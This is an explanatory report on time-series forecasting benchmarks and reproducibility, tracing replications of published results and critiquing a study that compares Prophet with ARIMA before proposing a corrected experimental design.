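Another problem with the benchmark's chickenpox data was that the standard software library supplies week-to-week changes instead of the original case counts, which removes much of the slow variation that models could use. Martin and colleagues recommend the original counts, on which ARIMA with Fourier terms again had the lowest error, at 0.510, compared with 0.525 for the best graph network.

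Martin and colleagues forecast six traffic datasets with linear autoregressions on the last 12 observations, using a separate equation for each step ahead. Adding Fourier terms for the time of day reduced the error by 8% to 22%, but graph networks remained clearly more accurate. Some of the best results came from training a graph network to correct the linear model's errors. In the paper's table, these combinations beat the other models on only two of the four traffic-flow datasets, although Martin and colleagues describe the advantage on flow data as consistent.

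### How benchmarks run ARIMA

Two benchmarks, *GIFT-Eval* (2024) and *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), are prominent in comparisons of foundation models, and both include automatic ARIMA. *GIFT-Eval* tests 17 baseline methods, including statistical ones, and supplies training data that do not overlap with its test data. According to *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025), it contains over 144,000 series and has forecast horizons of up to 900 steps. *fev-bench* has 100 forecasting tasks.

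In Ebrahim and colleagues' timing test, automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds for a monthly series of 96 observations, compared with 0.05 seconds for the foundation model TimesFM-3 on an ordinary processor. ARIMA is even harder to run on data recorded every minute, because a daily cycle then has 1,440 steps. Benchmark designers can reduce the running time by setting a time limit, shortening the history or using a smaller seasonal period, but each choice changes the ARIMA procedure they test.

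Shortening the history can remove seasonality from the model. For example, AutoGluon's older default of 2,500 time steps covers only 1.7 days of minute-by-minute data, which is too short for the usual algorithm to fit a daily pattern.

In fev-bench, if a method crashes or exceeds the time limit on a task, it receives the seasonal naive method's error for that task. The benchmark then compares every method with the seasonal naive through a skill score:

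skill = 1 − exp(mean of log(method's error / seasonal naive's error))

Suppose ARIMA's error is 20% below the seasonal naive's on every task it completes. Its skill score is 20% if it completes all 100 tasks but 14.5% if it fails on 30, even though the forecasts it does produce are no worse.

This rule had little effect on the best statistical method in fev-bench, an ensemble of classical methods. The ensemble failed on four tasks and had a skill score of 16.4% for point forecasts. If it had done as well on those four as on the others, its score would have been about 17.0%, still far below Chronos-2's 35.5%. Newer models have since moved to the top. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the leaders.

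Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from extra inputs, such as prices and promotions. On 42 tasks with extra inputs that change over time, its skill score for quantile forecasts was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. ARIMA can also use such inputs as regressors, so a fair comparison would give them to both models.

fev-bench also has a rule for direct leakage. The makers of a foundation model must report which test datasets they used in training, and the benchmark replaces the model's results on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt. For Moirai-2.0 this affected 28 of the 100 tasks, so more than a quarter of its comparison with ARIMA is really between Chronos-Bolt and ARIMA. The rule does not cover indirect leakage. It also permits training on the same data at a different frequency, such as daily totals of an hourly test series, which Meyer and colleagues regard as leakage. Shchur and colleagues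 accept that only withheld or future test data would remove the problem completely, but argue that such tests are too slow or reveal too little for people who are developing models.

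## Have published forecasting results been reproduced?

Few researchers have repeated a published forecasting comparison and reported whether they got the same numbers. In the best-documented attempt, Boylan and colleagues wanted to apply the methods of a paper by Don Miller and Dan Williams to new data, and first tried to reproduce its results. The paper had won an award from the International Journal of Forecasting for 2002–2003. Two teams attempted the reproduction with help from Miller and Williams, and neither obtained the published figures.

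### Two teams and one award-winning paper

Miller and Williams studied seasonal factors, the multipliers that describe a typical year. A December factor of 1.2 means December is 20% above average. Classical decomposition, the standard way to estimate these factors, gives noisy estimates when there are only a few years of data. They therefore tested two formulas, James-Stein and Lemon-Krutchkoff, which move the factors closer to 1. They also proposed rules for choosing among the three methods, based partly on skewness, a measure of how lopsided the factors are. Their test used 55 monthly series from the first M-Competition.

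To forecast a series, an analyst divides it by its seasonal factors, extends the result with one of three exponential smoothing methods, and multiplies the factors back in. The last 18 months of each series are the test data. The analyst still has to make many small decisions, including how to pick a smoothing method for each series and what starting values to use. Exponential smoothing needs starting values because it updates a level, and usually a trend, with each new observation.

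Team A worked in MATLAB and got the list of 55 series from Miller and Williams. Team B worked in Excel with only the paper and the public competition data, and identified the same 55 series. In the first round, both teams guessed that smoothing starts from the first observation, with the first month's change as the initial trend. Each used its own software's formula for skewness.

The teams also differed on choices that the paper left open. Team A moved the forecast origin through the 18 test months and picked the smoothing method with the lowest MAPE on those months, which makes the results look better than they should. Team B forecast all 18 months from one origin and picked the smoothing method on the training data.

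For the second round, Miller and Williams supplied their skewness formula and starting values. Their starting trend is the change in the average from the first year to the second, divided by 12, and their starting level is the first year's average minus 5.5 times the trend. If the two averages are 100 and 124, smoothing starts from a level of 89 and a trend of 2 a month.

The choice of skewness formula affects the results. For the same 12 monthly factors, Miller and Williams's formula gives a skewness of 0.88 when MATLAB's gives 1.00 and Excel's gives 1.15. In the first round, the rules recommended Lemon-Krutchkoff for 34 series in team A's replication and 36 in team B's. With Miller and Williams's formula, both teams got 30, compared with the 31 that Miller and Williams had reported.

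In the third round, team A adopted team B's single forecast origin, its selection on the training data, and its starting points for the optimiser. Ten series still gave different errors, and the teams traced all ten differences to their optimisers. On series 37, Excel's optimiser had stopped at a local minimum, where the fit is better than at nearby values but not the best possible. It chose a smoothing parameter of 0.35 when started from 0.1, but chose the better value of 0.01 when started from 0.01. When team B corrected this, the fit to the training data improved, but its forecasts for that series got worse by about 2.5 percentage points.

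The table follows the two teams through the rounds. The errors are average MAPEs for classical decomposition over all 55 series.

| Results | Main change | Series per recommended method | 1 month ahead | 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, first | own guesses | 34 / 8 / 13 | 8.02% | 10.72% |
| Team A, second | original authors' formulas | 30 / 9 / 16 | 8.07% | 10.90% |
| Team A, third | team B's choices | 30 / 9 / 16 | 7.02% | 13.00% |
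| Team B, first | own guesses | 36 / 8 / 11 | 7.09% | 12.94% |
| Team B, second | original authors' formulas | 30 / 9 / 16 | 6.96% | 12.94% |
| Team B, third | series 37 corrected | 30 / 9 / 16 | 7.01% | 12.98% |
| Miller and Williams | – | 31 / 10 / 14 | – | – |

Using the original authors' formulas barely changed the errors. When team A switched to team B's choices, the errors changed far more, and the 18-month error rose by about a fifth.

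Boylan and colleagues report that 23 of the 60 final error figures still differed between the teams, but their printed table shows 25 differences, none larger than 0.05 percentage points.

The two teams' results agreed exactly once they used identical smoothing parameters, which shows that the written-down choices determine the results. But team A had copied team B's choices, so the agreement doesn't show that Miller and Williams made the same ones. The final figures remained very different from the published ones, and nobody established why. Boylan and colleagues think that more information in the original paper could have resolved every issue they found except the differences between software packages.

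Some of the paper's conclusions also changed. Lemon-Krutchkoff still beat classical decomposition on average over all 55 series, by 0.4% to 5.2% depending on the horizon, compared with 1.6% to 6.7% in the original. Miller and Williams had found that James-Stein matched or beat classical decomposition at every horizon, but in the teams' results its error was 6% higher than classical decomposition's at one month ahead and clearly lower only at three months.

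The rules for choosing a method also failed. On the 9 series for which they recommend James-Stein, James-Stein was the best method at only one of five horizons. On the 16 series for which they allow either James-Stein or classical decomposition, Lemon-Krutchkoff was best at all five. Using Lemon-Krutchkoff for all 25 series would usually have given better forecasts than following the rules.

### How close is close enough?

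Because optimisers differ, Boylan and colleagues distinguish exact reproduction, in which the numbers are identical, from approximate reproduction, in which independent researchers get within a stated percentage of the original result. The two teams reproduced each other's final results to within 0.4%.

A tolerance is useful only if it is smaller than the difference a study is meant to establish. At 18 months, Lemon-Krutchkoff's lead over classical decomposition was only 0.4%, so two researchers could each be within 0.4% of the published errors and still disagree about which method was more accurate.

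Boylan and colleagues recommend publishing a flowchart as well as code. Running a paper's original code should give exactly the same numbers, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. Someone who writes a new program from a flowchart will probably get only roughly the same numbers, but may discover the mistake. A flowchart is also easier to adapt and doesn't require knowledge of a particular programming language. Boylan and colleagues give the example of APL, which fewer people can read today than 30 years ago.

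Their own flowchart has four blocks: reading and cleaning the data, specifying parameters, forecasting, and measuring accuracy. It lists all the series they used, the limits on each smoothing parameter, and the optimiser's starting values. They say the same blocks would suit the Box-Jenkins approach, with identification and estimation in the second block.

### Simple benchmarks from the first M-Competition

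Even very simple methods have been hard to reproduce. In *M-competition*, Simmons (1986) tried to reproduce the first competition's results for Naïve 2, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. Simmons followed the published description but got different seasonal factors. Simmons then wrote to Spyros Makridakis and learned that the organisers had shifted each series forward before calculating the factors, to avoid losing half of the last seasonal cycle.

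Boylan, Babai and colleagues (2016) found in *Reproduction of Forecasting Methods in the M Competitions* that this explanation was still incomplete. For example, Simmons had not specified how to apply the factors to the shifted data. They matched the competition's factors only after working out the missing details.

They also examined Naïve 1, which repeats the last value. It has no settings, but its reported error depended on how the organisers calculated the average. The competition used the median of all percentage errors on the training data, which was 5.9%. Taking the median for each series first, and then the median of those medians, gave 5.4%.

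For simple exponential smoothing, the published equation seems to be the problem. According to Boylan and colleagues, it feeds each forecast into the next, so the forecasts change with the horizon. The usual version gives the same forecast at every horizon. The table compares the average MAPE of both versions with the published results.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
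| Published results | 11.2% | 16.2% | 24.1% | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| Published equation | 11.2% | 16.5% | 24.8% | 16.6% | 30.9% |
| Flat forecast | 11.2% | 16.3% | 24.2% | 17.5% | 30.1% |

The flat forecast is closer at 3, 6 and 12 steps, and its median errors are within 0.1 points of the published ones at all five horizons. The organisers' program therefore probably used flat forecasts rather than the equation in the article. For moving averages, the published procedure came closer than a flat forecast, but its MAPE still differed from the published values by up to 1 point.

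### How often do replications support the original?

Evanschitzky and Armstrong (2010), in *Replications of forecasting research*, counted the replications in the two leading forecasting journals from 1996 to 2008. Replications made up 8.4% of the empirical papers in these journals, compared with 2.2% in the Journal of Marketing Research and 18.1% in the American Economic Review. Of the forecasting replications, 35.3% fully supported the original findings, 45.1% partly supported them and 19.6% did not support them.

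These percentages would fit 18, 23 and 10 papers out of 51, so the failure rate is probably based on about ten papers. The original studies also weren't a random sample. Researchers may prefer to replicate findings they doubt, which would make failures more common in this sample than in forecasting papers generally.

None of these studies measures how often current Prophet or ARIMA papers can be reproduced. The census ends nine years before Prophet was released, and the attempts by Simmons and by Boylan's teams cover only a few smoothing and naive methods from one competition.

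### Rules at the International Journal of Forecasting

When Boylan and colleagues wrote their 2015 paper, the journal already required public data and a description detailed enough for replication. But they found that reviewers and editors seldom asked for enough detail to reproduce the results.

Since July 2023, the journal has required authors to share data and code unless the editor-in-chief accepts a reason not to, according to the International Institute of Forecasters, whose official journal it is. The journal accepts a paper only after a reproducibility check. If the results deviate from the paper, the authors get a chance to explain or correct them. If the results can't be reproduced at all, the journal rejects the paper. The institute's *Submit an article* page still only requests code and data.

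Cardiff University's *Professor Bahman Rostami-Tabar appointed Reproducibility Editor for the International Journal of Forecasting* (2026) says that the journal's team and the certification agency CASCaD together reproduce over 100 papers a year, but does not say how many pass at the first attempt. *Reproducibility in the International Journal of Forecasting* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026), which gives guidance for authors, asks for the exact version of every software package, the expected running time, and a list showing which script produces each table and figure.

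These checks would catch many of the problems that Boylan's teams encountered, because code contains the starting values and selection rules that a paper may omit. But a paper with a badly specified benchmark can still pass. If the authors left ARIMA's seasonal period at 1 for monthly data, rerunning their code would reproduce the same weak forecasts.

*Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2023), a larger audit in a neighbouring field, gives some idea of what such rules can achieve. More than 700 reviewers checked nearly 500 articles published in *Management Science* before and after the journal introduced a data and code rule in 2019. When reviewers had the necessary data, software and hardware, they fully or largely reproduced over 95% of the articles published under the new rule. For 29% of articles, however, at least some of the data were inaccessible.

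### Checks in M4 and M5

Forecasting competitions give everyone the same data, so the organisers can rerun a method if they have its code. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the M4 organisers reproduced the vast majority of the submitted methods. In M5, which Kaggle hosted in 2020 and which attracted 8,229 participants, the organisers reproduced only the winning methods, whose code had to be supplied, and a few others from the top 50. Many of the remaining entrants did not respond to repeated requests.

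The M4 organisers also recorded ten predictions about the results two and a half months before the competition ended (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition*). Recording them in advance prevents the organisers from later claiming they had expected a surprising result, but it doesn't test whether anyone else can obtain the same forecast errors.

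Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, independently tried to reproduce the M4 results by rebuilding key methods in Python. Their results matched the published ones for the naive methods and differed slightly for the statistical methods. Their versions of the machine-learning methods were much more accurate than the originals, so a researcher who used the published M4 figures as the benchmark for machine learning would have been comparing against unnecessarily weak forecasts.

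### Audits from 2026

The most recent checks mostly concern neural networks. *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) tested how well the original authors' code reproduces the published results of TS2Vec, a network that converts time series into lists of numbers for tasks including forecasting. The paper reports that 15 of 16 headline figures came within 5% of the published ones. The researchers could not match the results exactly because they could not recreate the original software environment.

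The exception was an average rank on a collection of classification datasets, which was 2.78 instead of 2.40. Average accuracy on the same collection fell only from 0.712 to 0.706. When methods have similar accuracy, a small change can move a method several places on individual datasets.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TSFLab*, found a code link in only about one in five of 1,707 forecasting preprints posted since 2020. They then had AI agents rebuild the methods of four recent papers that had no official code, three times each. When the agents used the researchers' own instructions and tools, 73% of the 96 results came within 10% of the published error. The share was between 21% and 46% in the three other setups, which gave the agents an existing forecasting library or no library.

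A failed reproduction does not prove the original paper wrong, since the agent may have made the mistake. When Shen and colleagues removed the instructions, only 3 of 12 attempts passed review, and every rejected attempt had split a standard dataset at the wrong dates. A 10% margin is also wide for comparing methods. MetaARIMA's lead over automatic ARIMA, for instance, never exceeded 7.6%.

Shen and colleagues also report that the official code for Informer, a 2021 neural network, accidentally left the last batch of test data out of its evaluation, and that many later studies adopted settings influenced by this mistake. Anyone who reran the code would have reproduced the published forecast errors without noticing the missing data.

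## What does a line-by-line check of one Prophet and ARIMA study show?

Shapiro and Panvelwala argue in their January 2026 study that Prophet makes forecasts easier to repeat, and that analysts should weigh reproducibility alongside accuracy when choosing a method. They don't propose a new method or claim that Prophet is the most accurate one. They print most of their code in the paper, which few forecasting studies do. Without the code, most of the problems below would have been impossible to find.

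Shapiro and Panvelwala compare Prophet with several ARIMA models and with Random Forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. They use two daily series, Tesla's closing share price from 2015 to 2024 and the total number of items sold by a group of shops from 2013 to 2017. Each series is split once into training and test data, with the final year as the test year. All methods forecast the natural logarithm of the price or sales, so an error of 0.1 means the forecast is off by roughly 10%. The table gives the RMSE.

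| Method | Tesla | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 0.0980 | 0.1211 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.0642 | 0.2741 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 0.0641 | 0.3427 |
| ARIMA(2,1,2) | 0.0640 | 0.3503 |
| Seasonal ARIMA(1,1,1)(1,1,1), period 7 | – | 0.3118 |
| Random Forest | 0.0751 | 0.2690 |

Prophet's error was about 53% higher than ARIMA's on the Tesla data, which Shapiro and Panvelwala report openly. On the retail data, Prophet's error was 56% lower than that of the best ARIMA model. The paper's discussion emphasises a reduction of about 65%, which is correct but only relative to the two non-seasonal ARIMA models with hand-picked orders.

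### What each method was given

Prophet received a yearly cycle, a weekly cycle and a list of US holidays. Only one ARIMA model had a weekly cycle, and none had a yearly cycle or holidays, although ARIMA can include a yearly cycle through Fourier terms and holidays through indicator variables.

This probably matters a lot for the retail result. The paper's description of its retail data matches a dataset from Kaggle, a data competition site. Obeidat, Smith and colleagues (2021) show in *Fine-Grained Time Series Forecasting at Scale With Facebook Prophet and Apache Spark* that sales in that dataset rise from year to year, peak in summer and fall in winter. The study forecasts from 31 December, near the low point. Forecasts from a non-seasonal ARIMA model with d = 1 and no constant soon level off, so they stay near the winter level all year. If July sales are twice December's, the July forecast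 is 0.69 too low on the log scale, about twice the largest RMSE in the table.

Any reasonable method that accounts for the yearly cycle should beat these ARIMA models on such data, so the result can't show whether Prophet models the cycle better than ARIMA would.

The seasonal ARIMA model did worse than the automatic non-seasonal one, which Shapiro and Panvelwala take as a sign that automatic selection can beat a seasonal specification. But they tried only one set of seasonal orders. The seasonal model uses both an ordinary and a seasonal difference, so it can extend a recent slope, as a model with d = 2 can. If it picked up the decline from summer to winter, its forecasts for 2017 would have kept falling.

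The study has no simple baseline. For the retail data, repeating the sales from 364 days earlier would have captured both the weekly and yearly cycles, because 364 days is exactly 52 weeks. For the Tesla data, the obvious baseline is the last price. The three ARIMA models scored almost the same on Tesla because p and q hardly matter for a stock price.

Shapiro and Panvelwala tested three ARIMA specifications on Tesla and four on the retail data, but only one Prophet configuration. They conclude that Prophet reduces the variation between analysts. The experiment can't support this, because results from one configuration show no variation to compare with ARIMA's. Two Prophet users could easily disagree about the trend setting τ, the holiday list, or whether to take logarithms.

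The study includes code for a rolling-origin evaluation with a 90-day horizon, but only for Prophet, and the results tables don't include that evaluation. The text gives 8 to 10 forecast origins for Tesla, but Prophet's cross-validation tool would produce 14 with the printed settings.

Random Forest had a different disadvantage. One of its inputs is the average of the last seven values. In training, this average includes the value that the model is supposed to predict, but in the test-year forecasts it covers only earlier days. The model therefore learns to rely on information that it doesn't have when forecasting. The code includes the comment "no leakage", which is true of the test data but not of this input.

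### Which data produced the results?

According to the paper, the Tesla dataset has 2,609 rows and excludes days without trading. But 2,609 is the number of weekdays from 1 January 2015 to 31 December 2024. US stock exchanges close on nine or ten weekdays a year, so they were open on only 2,516 of those days. The first date in the dataset, 1 January 2015, was a market holiday.

The dates raise two more problems. Shapiro and Panvelwala say they downloaded the data on 15 December 2024, but the data run to 31 December, 16 days later. The download function they use also excludes the end date, so the printed code would return data only up to 30 December, even if someone ran it today.

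The paper's prices don't match Tesla's either. Tesla split its shares five for one in 2020 and three for one in 2022, and the code requests split-adjusted prices. Every adjusted closing price from 2015 to 2019 is below $30. Those five years contain half of the trading days, so the median for the whole decade must also be below $30, but the paper gives $183.94. The paper also gives a maximum of $363.54 in late 2021, but the adjusted price reached about $410 then and had risen above $430 by the stated download date.

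The forecast errors are also inconsistent with Tesla's prices. Tesla closed 2023 at about $248, and the ARIMA(1,1,1) forecast for 2024 should level off close to that. The price was below $200 for most of February to June 2024, and on each of those days the log error would have been at least 0.217, or 0.047 when squared. The published RMSE of 0.064 over 252 days means that the squared errors add up to only 1.03, and 22 such days would be enough to reach that total. By December the price was above $400, so the errors would have been even larger. A forecast of $248 for the whole year would have had an RMSE close to 0.3. One-day-ahead forecasts would have had an RMSE of about 0.04, so they wouldn't explain the published figure either.

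The retail data have similar problems. The paper gives the minimum daily total as 316.51 units and the maximum as 2,302.92, but totals of whole items can't have decimals. Shapiro and Panvelwala don't mention any earlier step that would produce the decimals.

The study names the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, as its data source. The number in its download link, 396, belongs to *Sales Transactions Weekly* (Tan, 2014). That dataset contains 52 weekly quantities for each of 811 products, so it can't provide the study's 1,826 daily observations.

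The Kaggle dataset fits the description much better, with five years of daily sales for 50 items in 10 shops. But each item sells an average of about 52 units a day in each shop, so the 500 series add up to about 26,000 units a day, while the paper's average is 1,047. A single shop would average about 2,600, so using one shop instead of all ten doesn't explain the difference.

The results seem to come from the smaller series. Dividing Prophet's MAE by its MAPE (as a fraction) gives a rough average of the logged sales of 0.0913 / 0.0133 = 6.86, or about 960 units a day. For Kaggle's totals, the logged average would be above 10.

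An independent test on the Kaggle data also gives a different level of accuracy. Dinevski (2021), in *Facebook Prophet Tutorial*, trained Prophet on the first four years and tested it on 2017, as Shapiro and Panvelwala did, but with a separate model for each shop. The absolute errors came to about 5.4% of sales, compared with an average error of about 9% for Prophet in Shapiro and Panvelwala's study. Adding the ten shops' forecasts together couldn't raise the 5.4% figure, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The two tests used different settings, so this is weaker evidence than the decimals or the average.

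The published results therefore don't come from the datasets the paper describes, or at least not from the versions anyone else can obtain. Nothing in the paper explains how this happened.

### Where the text and the code disagree

The printed search for automatic ARIMA allows values of p, d and q from 0 to 2. Shapiro and Panvelwala report that it selected ARIMA(3,1,3) for Tesla and ARIMA(2,1,3) for the retail data, but both models include a 3, which is outside that range. They must have used a different search, or different limits, from the ones they printed.

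The search also uses AIC to compare models with different values of d, which is unreliable. It skips every model that raises an error, and the code turns off all warnings, so readers can't tell which candidates failed or did not converge. According to the paper's text, the hand-picked models for the retail data were fitted to the differenced series, but the code fits them to the undifferenced series with d = 1, which differences it once. If the text is right, the sales were differenced twice.

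A more serious gap is that the listings for the non-seasonal ARIMA models omit the forecasting step. They only fit each model and print its AIC. Later code uses a variable holding the automatic model's Tesla forecasts, but these listings never create it. The missing step would show whether ARIMA forecast the whole year from one origin or received new prices along the way.

The appendix doesn't fill this gap, because its code for the results tables contains the published forecast errors as typed-in numbers, under the label "Example". Anyone who runs it gets the published tables whatever the fitted models produce. If the code calculated the errors from the forecasts, running it would check the published results.

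Shapiro and Panvelwala describe their code as executable without modification, but parts of it would fail. One appendix example, which isn't used for the results, pairs 3 holiday names with 18 dates. This would cause an error because pandas, the Python library that handles the data tables, requires columns of equal length. A plotting function would also fail because it refers to a "date" column in Prophet's forecasts, but that column is called "ds".

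According to the text, an environment file specifies exact software versions, but the printed file gives only minimum versions, such as pandas 2.0.0 or later. Pandas 3.0 removed an option that the study's code uses to fill in missing values, so the code can stop before fitting any model on a new installation that follows the file.

Some errors in the text do not affect the forecasts. For example, the text gives Prophet's default for the weekly cycle as four pairs of curves, but the default is three, and the code uses that default.

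### Percentage errors and intervals

The study calculates MAPE on the logarithms, not on the prices or sales. Its formula is

MAPE = mean of 100 |log y(t) − f(t)| / |log y(t)|

where f(t) is the forecast of log y(t). Prophet's MAE on Tesla was 0.0796. A log error of that size is about 8% of the price, since exp(0.0796) = 1.083. The paper's MAPE is 1.41%, because the formula divides the error by the logarithm of the price, which averages about 5.65.

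This percentage depends on the currency unit. Quoting the price in cents multiplies it by 100, which adds log 100 = 4.61 to both the actual value and the forecast. The error stays at 0.0796, but the average denominator rises to about 10.25, so MAPE falls to 0.78%. At a price of $1 the logarithm is zero, so the percentage is undefined, and the code leaves such days out.

Here is what the log errors mean in more familiar terms:

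| | MAE in logs | Published MAPE | Approximate error in price or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, Tesla | 0.0796 | 1.41% | 8% |
| ARIMA(1,1,1), Tesla | 0.0509 | 0.90% | 5% |
| Prophet, retail | 0.0913 | 1.33% | 10% |
| Automatic ARIMA, retail | 0.2252 | 3.25% | 25% |

The methods rank the same by MAPE as by MAE on both datasets, apart from ties caused by rounding. But a manager who read that a sales forecast was off by 1.33% would order far too little safety stock.

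The Prophet intervals that the paper labels 95% are probably 80% intervals. The paper reports that they contained 100% of Tesla's prices and 83.8% of the retail sales. According to a copy of Prophet's documentation, notebook.community's *Uncertainty intervals*, the intervals are 80% by default, and users have to change the interval_width setting to get another level. The printed code never changes it.

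If Shapiro and Panvelwala ran that code, the retail intervals were close to their intended coverage and slightly too wide, but the paper describes them as somewhat too narrow. The intervals for Tesla were too wide either way.

The retail table also gives 95.3% coverage for seasonal ARIMA. If that figure comes from a 95% interval, which is the default in statsmodels, the table compares it with an 80% interval from Prophet. The paper gives no coverage figures for the other ARIMA models and says that ARIMA's intervals were not available for Tesla, but statsmodels can calculate intervals for every ARIMA model in the study.

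### The significance test

Shapiro and Panvelwala use the Diebold-Mariano test to compare Prophet with each of the other methods, and say that they allow for correlated errors. Their printed function has a setting for this, h, but at the default of h = 1 it uses only the ordinary variance and ignores correlation between days. Both printed examples use the default.

Raising h doesn't work because one line creates h weights for h − 1 covariances. With h = 2, the function counts the covariance between neighbouring days twice. With h = 3 or more, it stops with an error because the lists it multiplies have different lengths. The weights also differ from those of the Newey-West estimator that the paper names.

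The correction could be large. If the difference in squared error had a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, and the correlation faded geometrically at longer lags, the test statistic would shrink by a factor of √19, or 4.4. For Prophet against automatic ARIMA, it would go from 8.25 to 1.9 on Tesla, just short of significance at the 5% level, and from −13.23 to −3.0 on the retail data. Even with the right variance, each test would depend on a single year-long path from one origin.

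The paper's discussion also contradicts its test results. It says the tests confirm that Prophet is "statistically comparable to well-specified benchmark models" on both datasets, but the results table shows a significant difference in all nine comparisons, each with a p-value below 0.01. Prophet was worse in the four Tesla comparisons and better in the five retail ones.

### How much each problem matters

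| Effect | Problems |
|---|---|
| Could change the ranking | No yearly cycle or holidays for ARIMA; Random Forest's training input; one forecast origin per series; only one Prophet setting |
| Changes reported numbers, but not the ranking | MAPE on logarithms; coverage labelled 95%; test statistics that ignore correlation; number of cross-validation origins |
| Prevents reproduction | Data that don't match their stated sources; search limits that exclude the selected models; missing ARIMA forecasting step; minimum instead of exact software versions |

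The missing calendar information is the most important problem in the first group, because it favours Prophet on the only dataset where Prophet won. It doesn't affect the Tesla result in the same way, since Prophet lost there despite its extra inputs. The data problems are more fundamental than all the others, because nobody can check either ranking until someone finds the series behind the published errors.

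### A repaired experiment

A corrected version of the study could keep its question and both types of data. It would use the Kaggle sales, summed over all shops and items, and Tesla's adjusted closing prices from a file downloaded after the end of 2024. The design below evaluates both methods at several forecast origins and keeps the choice of settings separate from the test.

| | Retail | Tesla |
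|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1,826 daily totals | 2,516 trading days |
| Horizon | 90 days | 60 trading days |
| Origins for choosing settings | 26, every 25 days from 31 December 2014 | 16, every 60 trading days from 30 December 2016 |
| Origins for the test | 12, every 25 days from 31 December 2016 | the next 17, every 60 trading days |
| Simple baseline | sales 364 days earlier | last price |

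On the retail data, Prophet and ARIMA would each run twice, once with only the weekly cycle and once with the yearly cycle and US holidays as well. The first comparison would show which method forecasts better without the extra calendar information, and the second would show which makes better use of it. At each forecast origin, an automatic search with a weekly period would choose ARIMA's orders, and Prophet would be refitted. If ARIMA failed to fit, the simple baseline's forecast would replace its forecast, and the results would list every failure.

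Each method would also get six settings in the version with full calendar information. For Prophet, these could be three values of τ, each with 5 or 10 pairs of yearly curves. For ARIMA, they could be 3, 5 or 10 pairs, each with d = 0 or d = 1. The setting with the lowest error on the earlier origins would provide the method's main result. Running the other five on the test origins as well would show how much each method's accuracy depends on its settings, which is what Shapiro and Panvelwala wanted to know about Prophet.

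Both methods would forecast logarithms, and the analyst would convert the forecasts back to dollars or items before scoring them. Without a correction, the converted forecasts are forecasts of the median, so MAE is a suitable main measure. Both methods would also produce 80% intervals, which the analyst would score by pinball loss and coverage.

Tesla's 17 test periods don't overlap, so the analyst could average the difference in error within each period and test the 17 averages. The 12 retail periods overlap, so printing all 12 differences would be more informative than calculating a p-value from them.

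Besides the code, the researchers would publish the two data files, the exact version of every package, and a file with every forecast, its origin and its date. Other people could then recalculate all the errors without fitting any models. If ARIMA with the yearly cycle and holidays matched Prophet's accuracy on the retail data, Prophet's advantage in the original study probably came from the calendar information. If Prophet were still clearly more accurate, that would be evidence for its way of modelling the trend and seasons, at least for this series.

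## Do standard workflows and explicit settings make results reproducible?

The problems with Shapiro and Panvelwala's data and code don't settle whether their main argument is right, because it concerns how people work with Prophet rather than these two datasets. It runs as follows:

- Prophet takes every series in the same format, a table with a date column named ds and a value column named y.
- It makes many choices automatically, such as where the trend may bend.
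- The remaining settings are visible in the code.
- These features reduce the variation between analysts who forecast the same series.
- Less variation between analysts makes results more reproducible.

Shapiro and Panvelwala don't claim that Prophet guarantees reproducibility. They write that analysts still have to document their data, preprocessing and settings.

They divide reproducibility into three dimensions. Data reproducibility means others can obtain the same data and prepare them the same way. Computational reproducibility means the same procedure gives the same numbers on another computer, within a small tolerance. Analytical reproducibility means others can reconstruct the modelling decisions and reach equivalent conclusions. The division is useful because a study can succeed on one dimension and fail on another. If the shop's analyst publishes the sales file and the code but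 no software versions, readers have the data and can see the decisions but may still get different numbers.

Shapiro and Panvelwala rate Prophet "high" and ARIMA "medium" on documented preprocessing, control of software versions and explicit settings. They give reasons but no scoring rule, and the two methods differ little on these points in their own study. The same functions prepare the data for both methods, one environment file installs both, and the ARIMA orders are as easy to read in the code as Prophet's settings.

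### Does Prophet reduce variation between analysts?

A standard format specifies the names of the columns but not their contents. The y column may hold sales or their logarithms, and a closed day may appear as a zero or a gap.

Even identical-looking tables can produce different forecasts. In *Prophet: A Hidden Seasonality Bug*, Ericsson Cognitive Labs (2026) loaded the Peyton Manning page views with two Python libraries, pandas and Polars. An equality check found no difference between the two tables, but Prophet forecast well from one and very badly from the other. The pandas table stored dates in nanoseconds and the Polars table in microseconds. Prophet's seasonal calculation treated both as nanoseconds, so it underestimated the time between the Polars dates by a factor of 1,000. A weekly curve then took about 19 years to complete a cycle. Prophet gave no error or warning. Version 1.3.0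 fixed the problem.

Other methods can use the same format and scripts. Nixtla's adapter runs automatic ARIMA with Prophet's syntax, so a user can switch by changing two lines of code. Nixtla also provides an environment file and commands to rerun each of its experiments. These advantages therefore come from the interface, and an automatic ARIMA with recorded settings is just as repeatable.

Prophet also leaves important choices open. Besides τ and the holiday list, analysts have to decide whether seasonal effects are additive (a fixed number of items) or multiplicative (a percentage of the trend). Suppose the shop averages 500 items a day and sells 100 more on Saturdays. If the average grows to 800, the Saturday forecast is 900 with additive seasonality and 960 with multiplicative seasonality.

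Prophet probably reduces variation between analysts' forecasts compared with ARIMA models that people build by hand from charts. It is much less clear that it does so compared with automatic ARIMA. Researchers could test this by giving a group of analysts the same series, asking each to use both programs, and comparing how widely each program's forecasts vary.

Less variation between analysts wouldn't necessarily mean better forecasts. Prophet uses additive seasonality by default. If multiplicative seasonality is right for the shop, ten analysts who all keep the default will produce the same Saturday forecasts, all 60 items too low. If five of them switch to multiplicative seasonality, the group's forecasts will differ, but the average error will fall to 30 items.

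Analysts don't have to agree on a model for their results to be reproducible. Someone who chooses a very unusual model can still let others reproduce every number by publishing the data and all the settings. But if two analysts both use Prophet's defaults and one has lost the data, the other can't reproduce that analyst's results.

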